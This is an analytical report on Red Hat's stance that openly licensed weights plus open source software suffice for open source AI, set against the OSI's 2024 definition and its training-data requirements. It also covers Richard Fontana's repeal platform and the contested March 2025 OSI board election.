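# Red Hat's position on open source AI and the Open Source Initiative's definition

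## The OSI definition of 2024 and the dispute over training data

Anyone may use, study, modify and share open source software for any purpose. The accepted criteria for such software are set out in the Open Source Definition, which dates from 1998. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a public charity, maintains the definition and approves the licences that meet it. Distributors must supply the source code, which is the text that programmers write and a compiler translates into a working program. The source code must be in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Software distributed only in compiled form, or with deliberately scrambled source code, does not qualify.

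An AI model has no obvious counterpart to source code. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and nobody writes them by hand. A training program adjusts them gradually using text, images or other material, known as the training data. A developer who wants a different model can change the data and train again from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of new data. It requires the model's weights but not the original training data. The material a developer edits, as a programmer edits source code, could therefore be the data, the weights, the training code or all three.

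Red Hat, the Linux company that IBM owns, considers openly licensed weights combined with open source software enough to call a model open source. Its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, set out this view in February 2025, after the OSI's 2024 definition had already asked for more.

### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024, and the definition was still at that version in July 2026. It starts from four freedoms that the OSI took from the Free Software Definition. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose (including to change its output), and share it with or without modifications. To exercise these freedoms, people need the preferred form for making modifications, which the OSI divides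 into data information, code and parameters for machine learning.

Data information is the contested part. It means a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must provide:

1. a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share: where it came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained, selected and labelled it, and how the developer processed and filtered it;
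2. a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it;
3. a list of all training data that third parties supply, and where to get it, even if they charge a fee.

The definition requires much more detail about training data than a line in a model's documentation about "text from the web". In *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), Benhamou and Reymond, two legal scholars at the University of Geneva, call the requirement "rather expansive" and note that it has no exception for trade secrets. They also judge it stricter than the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content.

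The code requirement covers the complete source code for training and running the system: the programs that process and filter the data, the training code with its settings, the testing code, the model architecture and the inference code, which runs the finished model. All of it must carry OSI-approved licences. The original Open Source Definition never required programmers to open their compilers. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that training code is treated differently because it follows no standards, while compilers do and can therefore be substituted for one another.

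The OSI asks for approved "terms" rather than approved licences for the parameters, because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. The terms must preserve the four freedoms, whatever legal instrument is used.

A shorter clause, on models and weights, matters most for Red Hat. It requires "Open Source models" and "Open Source weights", like complete AI systems, to come with the data information and the code that produced them. A developer who publishes only a weights file has therefore not published open source weights in the OSI's sense, however liberal the licence.

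### Four classes of data, and a gap between two texts

The OSI's FAQ sorts training data into four classes (open, public, obtainable and unshareable) according to what a developer may legally do with it. A hospital training a model to read chest scans might use an anatomy atlas under an open licence (open), medical web pages that anyone can view (public), annotated scans bought from a vendor (obtainable) and its own patients' records (unshareable). Under the FAQ, the hospital should describe the patient records in enough detail for another hospital to build a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

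| Class | What others can do with the data | What the FAQ asks for | What the definition's text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, modify and reshare it | The data itself | A description, plus a listing if it is publicly available |
| Public | Inspect it while it stays available | Full details of where to get it | A description and a listing |
| Obtainable | Get it from a third party, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it | A description and a listing |
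| Unshareable | Nothing, for reasons such as privacy | A detailed description | A description |

The first row contains a discrepancy between the OSI's FAQ and its definition. In the FAQ, the OSI writes that open data "must be shared" and counts all legally shareable training data as part of the preferred form. The definition itself requires only descriptions and listings. Maffulli sided with the FAQ in *Open Source and AI*, a 2025 slide deck he presented as the OSI's executive director, where his summary of version 1.0 includes the actual training dataset "when legally possible".

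A company that compiles a training set from out-of-copyright books and keeps it on its own servers could comply with the wording of the definition by describing the set, listing the sources and releasing its filtering code. According to the FAQ, it would have to release the set itself. The two requirements may have nearly the same effect on the day of release, since an outsider could rebuild the collection from the list and the code, but the difference grows as links stop working, a problem that the OSI acknowledges for public data. How far the OSI stands from those who demand open data therefore depends on which document one reads.

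### How the data rule came about

The OSI began work on a definition of open source AI in 2022, and its board set a deadline of October 2024. According to the OSI's account, the board also wanted the definition to come with examples of existing systems that met it. That condition mattered for training data because a stricter data rule would leave fewer examples.

In early 2024 four volunteer workgroups, with 32 listed members in total, each examined one system: Meta's language model Llama 2, the language models BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer vision project OpenCV. The members voted on which components from a list a person needs in order to use, study, modify or share the system. The forum post *Report on working group recommendations* explains that the organiser who compiled the votes graded each component by comparing its votes with the mean. Training code, inference code, architecture,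 parameters and supporting libraries were graded "required", and code for preparing the data "likely required". Training datasets were graded one level lower, "maybe required", as were usage documentation and the research paper.

The OSI then drew its line between "likely" and "maybe", a choice it admits was arbitrary. It wanted to test whether a definition that made datasets optional would let in systems that plainly were not open source, such as Llama. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, and the OSI concluded that the definition would still keep such systems out, although most of the reviewers could not find enough documentation to finish.

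Critics also attacked the vote itself. The Llama 2 group, in which two of the eight members worked for Meta, could vote −1 against a component, and the other groups could not. Nobody raised this until September 2024. The OSI then recounted without the negative votes and got the same grades, which is fair evidence that those votes did not decide the outcome. The larger weakness is that the votes support a ranking, with training code above training data, but do not establish where on it "required" should end. The OSI relies on that ranking in its FAQ, but it chose the cutoff itself, partly by looking at which systems would pass.

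The OSI called the data rule the most contentious outcome of the process, and on 10 and 11 October 2024 it brought 18 specialists to Paris for a workshop on training data. It released the definition less than three weeks later, before the workshop's white paper came out.

### The case for requiring all the training data

The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that the OSI definition makes no sense because it permits secret training data. He considers that data the source code of a neural network, since "it's how the model gets programmed". Bruce Perens, whom many credit with writing the original Open Source Definition, would keep using it instead of adopting a new one. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes his rule that the software must comply with the old definition and so must the training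 data, as the source code of the model.

Mo Zhou, who had been in the Llama 2 workgroup, made the argument in the most detail. Zhou is a developer of Debian, the volunteer-run Linux distribution whose guidelines were the basis for the Open Source Definition. In April 2025, he proposed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) that a model without its original training data or training program should not count as free enough for Debian's main archive. Eight other developers seconded the proposal, but Zhou withdrew it.

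His rationale, which Debian published with the proposal, begins with an analogy. The compiler gcc takes the file emacs.c and produces the text editor Emacs, just as training software takes training data and produces a model, so if emacs.c is source code, the training data is too. He then disputes the idea that fine-tuning is the normal way to modify a model. A developer may want to replace the tokenizer, which splits text into units, to support a new language. Others may want to increase how much text the model can handle at once or improve its architecture. He argues that the weights file is not enough for these changes, and that an outsider with only the weights cannot check whether the model learned from code under the GPL, a licence that obliges people to pass on their modifications under the same terms.

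The examples of deeper modification are good evidence against relying on weights alone, but weaker evidence against the OSI's definition, because a developer who swaps the tokenizer needs training code and suitable data, though not necessarily the original data. Zhou answers that a model rebuilt from a description is "a mimic" and a new work. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to verify or repair the original, but less to someone who wants a comparable model with one change.

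The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which wrote the four freedoms, makes a similar demand on different grounds. In October 2024 it announced in its *Free Software Supporter* that, for a machine learning application to be free, its software, training data and related scripts should all respect the four freedoms. In slides for FOSDEM, a developers' conference, in February 2025, the FSF stated that the non-software parts of machine learning have no equivalent of source code, but still concluded that "training data should be free", so that users can retrain from scratch. The FSF's reason is that users should control their own computing.

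Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected mainly to the timing of the definition. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) complains that the OSI does not require enough disclosure of training data for the public to reproduce a system, and that it weakened the requirement so that existing systems could qualify. He considers free, public training data the ideal but does not know whether it is the only acceptable arrangement, and he expects that deciding where to draw the line will take at least a decade. He wanted the OSI to publish recommendations and leave the word "definition" for later.

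### The OSI's reply

The OSI rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People write the Linux kernel line by line, and others can reliably rebuild it from its source. Large language models acquire their abilities in training, often unpredictably, and even their makers struggle to repeat a training run exactly. The OSI holds that training data matters for studying a model, but that practitioners do not necessarily use it to modify one.

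The legal argument against requiring developers to release training data is that they cannot always do so lawfully. Privacy law prevents hospitals from publishing patient records, and the law in many places lets a developer train on a work but not redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, which defended an earlier draft of the definition, gives the example of the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement in the United States, yet sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. A rule requiring the data's release could therefore make Pythia open source only in Japan, and a model could lose its open source status if someone withdrew its dataset. Federated learning trains a model across separate sites without pooling their data, so there is no single dataset to release.

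The OSI therefore concludes that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while proprietary developers went on training on everything else. By 2025, however, researchers had trained seven-billion-parameter language models on openly licensed text alone, and these were competitive with the first two generations of Llama at that size. Those Llama models were no longer among the leading models by then, so the OSI's concern that a strict rule would handicap open source AI still holds, though in a milder form.

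The OSI and the FSF would classify a medical application trained on private patient data differently. In the statement that FOSS Force quotes, the FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold such data. It would still call the application nonfree, but says that using it could be "ethically excusable". The OSI would call the same application open source, provided that the developer supplied the description, the code and the weights. Both would let the hospital use it. They disagree about whether a name that stands for a set of freedoms should cover a system whose developer has a good reason for not granting all of them.

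The OSI also cited the precedent of the GNU project, the FSF's own software project, which has long allowed free programs to depend on proprietary system libraries. A participant in the OSI forum thread *Training data access* argued, more persuasively, that the comparison is backwards. System libraries are already on the user's machine and one can replace another, whereas only the developer has the training data, and a different dataset gives different results.

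Some critics sought a compromise. The forum post *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposed requiring the training datasets but accepting data that is merely publicly available, such as the web archive Common Crawl. One respondent supported the idea but pointed out that public availability does not give a distributor such as Debian the right to pass the data on.

### The case for licensed weights alone

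Other critics think the OSI asks for too much. As Maffulli's slides summarise their complaint, developers have made thousands of Llama derivatives with new capabilities without needing Meta's training code or data-processing code. None of the top commercial releases meets the definition. On this view, the weights are the preferred form for making modifications because they are what people modify.

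The Open Weight Definition, an independent proposal that FOSS Force reproduces, has ten criteria modelled on the Open Source Definition. It requires release of the weights but not the training data, and the licence must allow redistribution and modification without discriminating between users or purposes. Where the OSI's rule refers to the form in which a programmer would *modify* a program, the proposal refers to the form in which a practitioner would *use* the weights, a test that a compiled program would also pass.

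Some of this camp's best arguments come from the OSI's own defenders. In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant replied to the advocates of open data that nobody retrains an open model just to replicate it before shipping it, the way Debian rebuilds software packages. People either fine-tune trained models to build new applications, the participant said, or retrain from scratch to build new and improved systems. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that Thierry Carrez, the OSI's vice chair, told an audience the day after the release that rebuilding models is not a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it. But someone who only fine-tunes has little need for the original training code or a full account of the data. If fine-tuning alone determines the preferred form, that counts against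 the OSI's requirements as well as Zhou's.

The OSI's answer is the right to fork, which means taking a project in a new direction on the same footing as its original developers. However well fine-tuning works, someone with only the weights cannot remove a suspect source from the data, change the filtering and train again, as those developers can. This answer is weaker for the largest models because they are expensive to train, and Zhou concedes in the proposal that volunteer communities cannot easily train them. It is stronger for small models, which people can rebuild on ordinary hardware, as one of Brockmeier's readers replied to Carrez.

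## Red Hat's statement of February 2025: openly licensed weights as the minimum

Chris Wright set out Red Hat's position in *Open source AI* (2025), a post on Red Hat's blog. He published it in early February 2025, no later than the 7th, when Red Hat put it at the top of a news roundup. The post's central sentence sets a "minimum threshold" of "open source-licensed model weights" and "open source software components". It mentions neither training data nor a description of it, so developers can meet Red Hat's minimum without the detailed description that the OSI requires of those who withhold their data.

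Wright calls the threshold a starting point and "not the final destination", and he encourages developers and regulators to keep working towards more transparency in training. He also writes that the view is not "an attempt at a formal definition". He gives the OSI's work as an example of such an attempt and describes it as still under way, although version 1.0 had come out three months earlier. Red Hat aimed to describe a kind of open source AI within reach of as many communities, organisations and vendors as possible.

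### What the wording leaves open

The post is not a definition and does not define its terms, so "minimum" is ambiguous. It could mean that a model needs openly licensed weights to count as open source, and the OSI would agree. It could also make the stronger claim that such weights, with open source software around them, are enough, which the OSI would not accept. "Threshold" suggests the stronger claim, since anything that crosses a threshold qualifies. A later Red Hat roundup instead described what open source AI "should include" at a minimum, which is compatible with asking for more. Wright probably means the stronger claim, because he presents the threshold as a practical way to do open source AI now, and a condition that is necessary but not sufficient would not tell anyone which models qualify.

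"Open source software components" is even vaguer, because Wright does not say whether it means only the tools that run or fine-tune a finished model or also the developer's own training and data-filtering code, which many companies keep private. Most of the projects he lists help people to run, adapt or monitor finished models, including RamaLama, which runs models locally, and TrustyAI, a toolkit for responsible AI. None of the projects is the code a developer used to train a particular model from scratch, so the minimum probably leaves that code out. In that case the software requirement excludes few downloadable models, because open source tools can run most of them. If Wright did mean to include training code, Red Hat's minimum would be much closer to the OSI definition, and the main difference would be the data information.

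The post does not make clear whether "open source-licensed" means a licence that the OSI has approved. Wright writes that weights need "all the permissions users receive under open source licenses", which would rule out a licence that bans particular uses or users. In an interview with Techstrong AI, Steve Watt, a vice president in Wright's office, complains that people use the term "open source AI" too loosely, and he favours familiar permissive licences such as Apache 2.0. He also warns that some developers fine-tune a model and then relicense it improperly. A model can therefore carry an open source licence that its developer had no right to grant, and a buyer may have to investigate the models it came from.

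### The argument from modification

Wright's case for the minimum has four steps:

1. In software, source code is the "preferred form" for making modifications.
2. Training data alone does not fill that role for a model. There is too much of it, and the complicated training process leaves only a "tenuous and indirect connection" between any one item and the model's behaviour.
3. Most improvements that the community now makes to models do not involve the original training data. Developers modify the weights or fine-tune the model.
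4. The freedom to make these improvements requires weights that carry all the permissions of an open source licence.

Training data does affect a model's behavior less directly than code affects a program's. A programmer can change how a menu behaves by finding and editing the lines responsible, but nobody can do the same with a language model's training text. The weights are no easier to read, though, and developers don't edit them by hand when fine-tuning. They start from the weights because it costs less than training a new model, which is a good reason but not the one Wright gives. Data also has a fairly predictable effect in bulk. For example, a developer who leaves out all the Finnish text will get a model that writes poor Finnish.

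Size is a weaker reason to distinguish model weights from source code. Wright says Linux has thirty million lines of code, more than any one person could read, and those lines are still source code.

Wright's argument that data alone is not the preferred form applies against Schneier and Perens, but not against the OSI, which does not treat data alone that way either.

Wright gives no figures for his claim about how people improve models, but it is very likely true, and the thousands of Llama derivatives support it. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it compared came with the data recipe that the OSI definition asks for. If hardly anyone can get the data behind a leading model, the small number of data-based modifications is poor evidence that nobody wants to make them. Even with the data, most people would probably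 still only fine-tune because of the cost, but some universities and public bodies could afford to do more.

The larger problem is Wright's conclusion that openly licensed weights are enough to make a model open source. He shows only that people need them to improve models in the usual way. To support the conclusion, he would also have to show that this kind of modification is the only freedom at stake, but the four freedoms include studying a system as well as changing it.

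### Adapting a model and rebuilding it

Suppose a maker of heating systems wants an assistant to answer its technicians' questions. It downloads a language model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, fine-tunes the model on its own service manuals, tests the answers and installs the result on the technicians' laptops. A year later it starts selling the assistant to other firms. The firm needs the licence, because a ban on commercial use would have stopped the project, but it never needs the text the model was originally trained on. Red Hat's minimum of openly licensed weights therefore covers everything the firm requires for this job.

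Then the technicians notice that the assistant keeps recommending one manufacturer's spare parts. The firm can measure the bias by asking the same question in many forms, and it can fine-tune the model again to reduce it. The bias may have arisen because one retailer's website made up too much of the training data, but the firm can't confirm that without the data or a full description of it.

The firm would have a harder problem if a publisher objected that the model had learned from its handbooks. More fine-tuning might stop the assistant from quoting them, but the firm would still be using weights that the handbooks helped shape. To get a model that had never learned from them, someone would have to retrain it from scratch on the rest of the data, or a close substitute, which takes the training code and a lot of computing power.

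| Task | Openly licensed weights | Weights, training code and a full account of the data | Weights, training code and the data itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model on the firm's manuals and sell the result | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Measure a bias in the answers | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Trace the bias to its source | Not enough | May point to likely sources | Allows a direct search |
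| Train again without one source | Not enough | Allows an approximation, if the firm can find substitute data | Enough, given the computing power |
| Rebuild the model | Not enough | Allows a substantially equivalent model | Allows a close copy |

Wright's argument therefore works for adapting a model, which is what most firms want to do. It gives no reason to think that people can investigate a model's origins, or rebuild it, without the data or a good description of it. Wright seems to recognise this gap himself, since in the same post he is concerned that the licence for the Chinese company DeepSeek's model does not clarify how the model was produced. His own minimum would not require that information either.

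### The roundtable of summer 2025

A few months after Wright's post, Red Hat's research magazine asked six people, four of them from Red Hat, what open source AI should mean. Each wrote a short statement, so the answers are personal views, not company policy. In *What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), the six disagreed about how much the weights are worth without the data.

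Jason Brooks, a manager in Red Hat's Open Source Program Office, defended the focus on finished models by pointing to the cost of retraining. Anyone with a laptop can download the Linux kernel's source code, patch it, compile it and run the result. Modifying a typical large language model by retraining it from its training data would take hardware and staff that only a very large organisation has. Brooks admitted that working from a pre-trained model may feel "like buying a car with the hood welded shut". But small organisations and individuals successfully modify and redistribute such models, and he argued that they can also audit a model by running it.

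Brooks is right about the cost for large models, but people also benefit from source code they never compile. Most Linux users have never built a kernel and rely on the minority who read the code and report problems. A university could similarly examine training data for a model's users without retraining anything. Auditing a model by running it is only a partial substitute, because it would reveal the heating firm's spare-parts bias but not its cause.

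Erik Erlandson, who leads work on AI and data science in Wright's office, was less satisfied with open weights. He called them a powerful enabler and noted that Red Hat promotes models that have them, but wrote that they "don't fully capture the open values of transparency or reproducibility". An open source project lets people build the software from source by a process they can inspect and repeat. Few language model projects publish detailed information about their pre-training data or the code that ran the training. Publishing both, Erlandson argued, would let everyone audit the data and methods for bias, safety and fairness.

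Erlandson also had a commercial argument. Red Hat built its business on packaging Red Hat Enterprise Linux, its main product, although customers could in principle build it from source themselves. Similarly, someone may have all the information needed to build a language model but lack the computing power and experience. Brooks gave this expense as a reason to work with finished models, while Erlandson saw it as a way for a company to make money. His argument weakens the idea that a firm like Red Hat has to choose between full transparency and a viable business, but it is less reassuring for the companies that pay for the original training. Erlandson had acknowledged their position a year earlier in SiliconANGLE's *How the open-source world is wrestling with security and licensing issues* (2024). He described training data and training code as the part "that is truly not very open", and said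 of companies that had spent a lot of money on models, "I don't blame them for not giving it away."

Kimberly Craven, who heads the Open Source Program Office, doubted that the traditional definition of open source suited AI. She wrote that developers can easily put open licences on inference tools and on frameworks such as PyTorch because these are clearly software, but that pre-trained models and datasets are harder to fit into the definition. Instead of "fixating on whether AI can fully conform" to it, she wanted the spirit of open collaboration to guide AI's development. That may be good advice for running a project, but it cannot settle whether a particular model should be called open source, because people who share that spirit still disagree about the data.

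Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote that some participants in the debate were "attempting to defend corporate policies". His example was open weights without open training data, which keeps part of the training process a trade secret. He did not name Red Hat, but its minimum permits that arrangement. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells platforms for running and adapting models, and its owner, IBM, develops its own models. This doesn't make Wright's argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely the step from the claim that most people don't need the data to the claim that developers needn't describe it, because vendors benefit most from that step.

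Scheirer was just as impatient with people who quibble over licences. He proposed judging openness by subsidiarity, the principle that control should go to the most local community able to make its own decisions. A special interest group that wants a customised assistant needs only open weights and an open architecture. University researchers who want to study exactly how a model works also need the training data. Scheirer would call both arrangements open source, to varying degrees. His two communities correspond closely to adaptation and study in the heating example, and he is right that their needs differ. But if both arrangements had the same label, researchers couldn't learn from it whether the data was available, which is what they most need to know.

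### Red Hat's wording from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Red Hat's executives had put more weight on training data. At the company's annual summit, which SiliconANGLE (2024) covered on 7 May, Red Hat announced that IBM was releasing its Granite models under an open source licence. In a post for Red Hat about the summit, Wright criticised models that are called "open" but in his view are not. He wrote that people may use them, often with restrictions, but the models may not accept contributions, "nor do they have open training data sets or weights". He also described work on an AI bill of materials, a record meant to give users more assurance about how developers had built a model.

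Ashesh Badani, the chief product officer, went further in his own post for Red Hat. He named "transparent training data and weights" among the principles of open source, along with permissive licences and the ability to contribute. He also argued that organisations need to know how a model was trained, and on what, before they consider fine-tuning it with their own data. The firm in the heating example can fine-tune the model without knowing this, but by Badani's reasoning it would be unwise to.

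In 2024, missing training data was one of the reasons given for why "open" models were not open source. Under Wright's February 2025 post, a model could qualify without it, though Wright still called for more transparency and treated openness about training as a goal. The post does not flatly contradict the 2024 statements, since neither executive had proposed a definition then.

Others at Red Hat continued to argue for open data. Deb Richardson, an editor on the company blog, argued in a Red Hat post from around the same time that if a model and its training data are both open, anyone can examine them for hazards and bias. Wright's minimum does not guarantee that kind of study. At KubeCon 2025, a conference for cloud software developers, Red Hat's developer advocate Kevin Dubois gave a stricter definition than his employer's. In ITdaily's *Red Hat warns*, he said that with open source AI,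 people can download a model at no cost, look into its training and data, and help to improve it. Many models that meet Red Hat's minimum would not meet this definition.

There is no sign that Red Hat had changed the minimum itself by November 2026. The roundup that reworded it still called it a starting point. In May 2025 Wright wrote on Red Hat's blog about systems built around "open source and open models", but he was describing a product strategy, so the phrase is weak evidence that he saw a difference between the two. In December 2025 he told Fierce Network (*Red Hat's CTO keeps an 'open' mind on AI*) that the company would continue to "default to open" and that open ecosystems were taking over, "especially in the software that supports these models". The new focus on data that he mentioned there was on the data customers feed to their models, not the data developers use to train them.

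During 2026 Red Hat's staff wrote and spoke about other aspects of openness. In *Why AI infrastructure must be built in the open*, Cheslock (2026) argued for open source infrastructure. In September, Brooks and his fellow manager Brian Proffitt discussed the flood of AI-written code in RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026). Proffitt's teams were adding forms to open source projects that ask contributors whether AI wrote a patch and, if so, what the prompts were. He wanted transparency about how contributors produced their code, which is separate from transparency about a model's training data.

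In October, *Building AI the open source way* (Proffitt, 2026) presented research by Red Hat and the Linux Foundation, an industry body that hosts many open source projects. Proffitt discussed developer productivity, burnout among project maintainers and the need for transparent AI governance. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, from the same month, reported that generative AI had halved coding time, but that respondents considered a quarter of incoming code contributions to be "AI slop". In November, *Trustworthy AI starts with community governance* (Brooks, 2026) discussed how projects such as Kubernetes and Fedora govern themselves in the age of AI.

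The OSI continued to distinguish open weights from open source AI, most recently in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026), a post on what each means for the four freedoms.

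## Red Hat and the OSI: no endorsement, and a staff lawyer's campaign for repeal

By April 2026 well over a hundred organisations and individuals had endorsed the OSI definition, but neither Red Hat nor IBM had. The Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations* lists Mozilla, Bloomberg, Intel, Samsung and SUSE, Red Hat's long-standing rival in commercial Linux.

Some endorsers were more enthusiastic than others. SUSE praised "a very thorough definition", while Bloomberg supported only the OSI's "initial efforts". Germany's Open Source Business Alliance signed even though it thought fully open data would be "an even better foundation". A company with reservations could therefore still endorse the definition, which makes Red Hat's absence a little more significant. But Google, Meta and Microsoft did not endorse it either, so Red Hat's absence is weak evidence of active opposition.

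Employees of those three companies had helped with the drafting, but nobody from Red Hat or IBM was on the Open Source Initiative's published lists of workgroup members, system reviewers and Paris workshop guests. The OSI also recorded a complaint from unnamed companies that the process had moved too fast for their staff to get an official position approved, for or against. Red Hat may have been one of them, but a shortage of time would explain its silence in October 2024 much better than its silence eighteen months later.

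As a company, IBM has been just as quiet. Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM employee, gave a conference talk on the subject in June 2025. In the abstract of *Defining Open Source AI*, Le Hors (2025) calls version 1.0 clearly "a work-in-progress", but that is one employee's opinion.

### Richard Fontana's objections

The strongest opposition at Red Hat came from Richard Fontana, one of its lawyers. He sat on the OSI's board from 2013 to 2019, where he largely oversaw the review of new licences.

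In November 2024, ZDNet reported Fontana's doubts about defining open source AI. He said that AI models have no clear analogue of source code. He considered open training data impractical for large models and warned that developers who disclose their data invite lawsuits. He also saw a definition as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that it should set the minimum a developer must provide and leave developers free to do more.

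The OSI would accept much of this, since it makes similar points in defence of its own data rule. The point about lawsuits is a more direct challenge to that rule, because a publisher could use the list of public sources that the OSI requires to check whether a developer had trained on its books. The risk of lawsuits explains well why companies resist disclosure, but it is a weaker reason for the public to do without it, since a publisher whose rights a developer has infringed needs the same information.

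Fontana's "floor" resembles the "minimum threshold" in Chris Wright's post for Red Hat three months later. Within a week of that post, on 1 February 2025, Fontana sat on the panel "When is an AI system free/open?", according to his FOSDEM speaker page, *Richard Fontana* (2025). The similar wording and timing do not establish that he helped write Red Hat's position, and he soon took a step that Red Hat had not.

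### The platform for repeal

In early 2025 Fontana stood for the OSI's board alongside Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who had attacked the definition in the week of its release. Their Shared Platform for OSI Reform had four planks:

- repeal the Open Source AI Definition;
- set up a process for reviewing licences that the OSI has already approved;
- reword a clause in the board agreement that requires directors to support the board's decisions in public;
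- let directors do their work for the OSI without using proprietary software.

Kühn's case for repeal began with his earlier complaints about the data requirement. In *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections*, Kühn (2025) added that the OSI wanted the European Union and other governments to adopt the definition officially. A mistake in the definition could then end up in law, where the OSI could not correct it alone.

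Fontana put more weight on the OSI's standing. In *Richard Fontana*, his candidate page on the OSI's website, he named his main concern as "preserving and expanding the OSI's authority and credibility" in maintaining the norms of open source. The OSI has no legal power to stop a company from calling its product open source, so it depends on people accepting its judgement. A definition that prominent free software advocates reject and no leading commercial model meets could make people less willing to accept the OSI's judgement on software licences too.

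The two candidates agreed on repeal but not on what was wrong with the data rule. Kühn wants developers to disclose more than the OSI requires, while Fontana thinks disclosure itself is legally risky. Kühn's replacement for version 1.0 would probably have been stricter, and Fontana's might well have been looser. Campaigning for repeal let them postpone that argument. Repeal would have meant that Red Hat's minimum no longer fell short of an official OSI definition, but the next definition might have required the data itself.

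In *A Vision for OSI's Future* (2025), a forum thread, Carlo Piana and McCoy Smith defended the definition against the charge of haste. Piana, a lawyer and sitting director seeking re-election, wrote that companies would have diluted the term "open source" if the OSI had left it undefined for AI, and that the EU's AI Act made a definition urgent. The Act has exceptions for open source AI, so somebody has to decide which systems get them. Smith, a lawyer standing for an individual seat, wanted to defend the definition and "if necessary" mend it.

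Piana's argument is a good reason to publish something in 2024, but regulators could also have read the recommendations that Kühn wanted the OSI to publish. Recommendations would have carried less weight, though, against a company that called its model open source anyway, which was the problem Piana most wanted to solve.

Fontana ran as an individual for a seat that the OSI's paying individual members vote on. His candidate page gives Red Hat as his employer but does not present the campaign as the company's. Neither that page nor Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, the fullest account of the dispute, contains any comment from Red Hat. Wright's post had not asked the OSI to withdraw its definition.

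### The election of March 2025

The OSI's board has twelve seats. Individual members vote on four of them, affiliate organisations such as Debian vote on another four, and the board appoints the rest. Both votes are advisory, because the sitting directors make the final choice.

The OSI advertised the election as being for two individual seats and one affiliate seat. It was actually for one individual seat and two affiliate seats, and the OSI corrected the mistake only after nominations had closed. FOSS Force criticised the late change, and Kühn asked the OSI to reopen nominations. He admitted that the error had helped him, since he was now competing for two affiliate seats against a small field. Fontana was left competing for one individual seat instead of two. At that stage Kühn blamed "innocent human error" and said he did not think anyone had rigged the vote.

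The dispute over the board agreement was more serious. Directors who sign it promise to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". They may disagree during deliberations, so a director who wanted to repeal the definition could argue for repeal in a meeting, but after losing the vote would have to support the definition in public. The reform platform called this "a code of silence" and asked for narrower, more conventional wording.

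According to Kühn, the OSI told candidates at orientation meetings on 19 and 25 February that only the winners would have to sign. Kühn wrote in a second version of his account, *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025), that Fontana had asked about this specifically and that Tracy Hinds, the board chair, had confirmed it.

Voting closed at 10 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 March. Kühn reported two days later that the OSI had emailed the candidates an hour after voting closed, giving them 47 hours to sign the board agreement and saying that it would not announce the results until all of them had signed. *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?* (2025), a repost of Kühn's account, reproduces the email, which called the time limit "a hard deadline".

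Kühn and Fontana returned signed agreements on time but had struck out the clause about public support. The OSI did not accept the altered documents and excluded both men from the count. It also excluded Bentley Hensel, who had signed the full agreement but returned it late.

The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) gives the totals for the candidates who remained:

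| | Affiliate seats | Individual seat |
|---|---|---|
| Seats to fill | 2 | 1 |
| Candidates counted | 4 | 5 |
| Ballots cast | 48 | 159 |
| Valid ballots | 47 | 148 |
| Empty ballots | 1 | 11 |
| Winners | Carlo Piana and Ruth Suehle | McCoy Smith |

Voters had ranked the candidates, so when the OSI removed Fontana's name, a ballot that put him first counted for that voter's next choice, if there was one. Some of the empty ballots may have ranked only excluded candidates, but the OSI's totals combine these with ballots that voters left blank.

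Kühn then accused the OSI of tampering with the ballots. In the forum thread *Announcing the new directors of OSI board*, Sammy Fung, who represented a Hong Kong affiliate, asked for the original results with every candidate included. The OSI had still not released them in July 2025, when Kühn was promoting a petition for their release. Nobody outside the OSI can therefore tell whether either reform candidate would have won. Even a full count would measure support for repeal only roughly, since people could have voted for Fontana because of his experience with licences or because of any of the other three planks.

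### The OSI's defence

Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, told Open Source Watch that the OSI had acted because it heard during voting that some candidates might not intend to sign a mandatory agreement. He later told Kühn that the document the two men returned was not the one the board had sent them, or the one every other candidate and director had signed. Hinds said the agreement had existed in its current form for five years, and that no previous candidate had publicly announced while running that they would not sign it.

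The OSI's supporters also defended the clause itself. Piana called a united public voice "good governance" and thought anyone who could not accept it should step aside. Smith, who had worked for a company that told its staff to "disagree and commit", believed that directors undermine their own board's decisions by campaigning against them. In the thread *What do you think of the Board Agreement?*, one participant asked how public complaints about decisions the board had already voted on would help the OSI's staff. A supporter of the platform replied that the wording was too vague and broad, and that other free software charities did not seem to use it.

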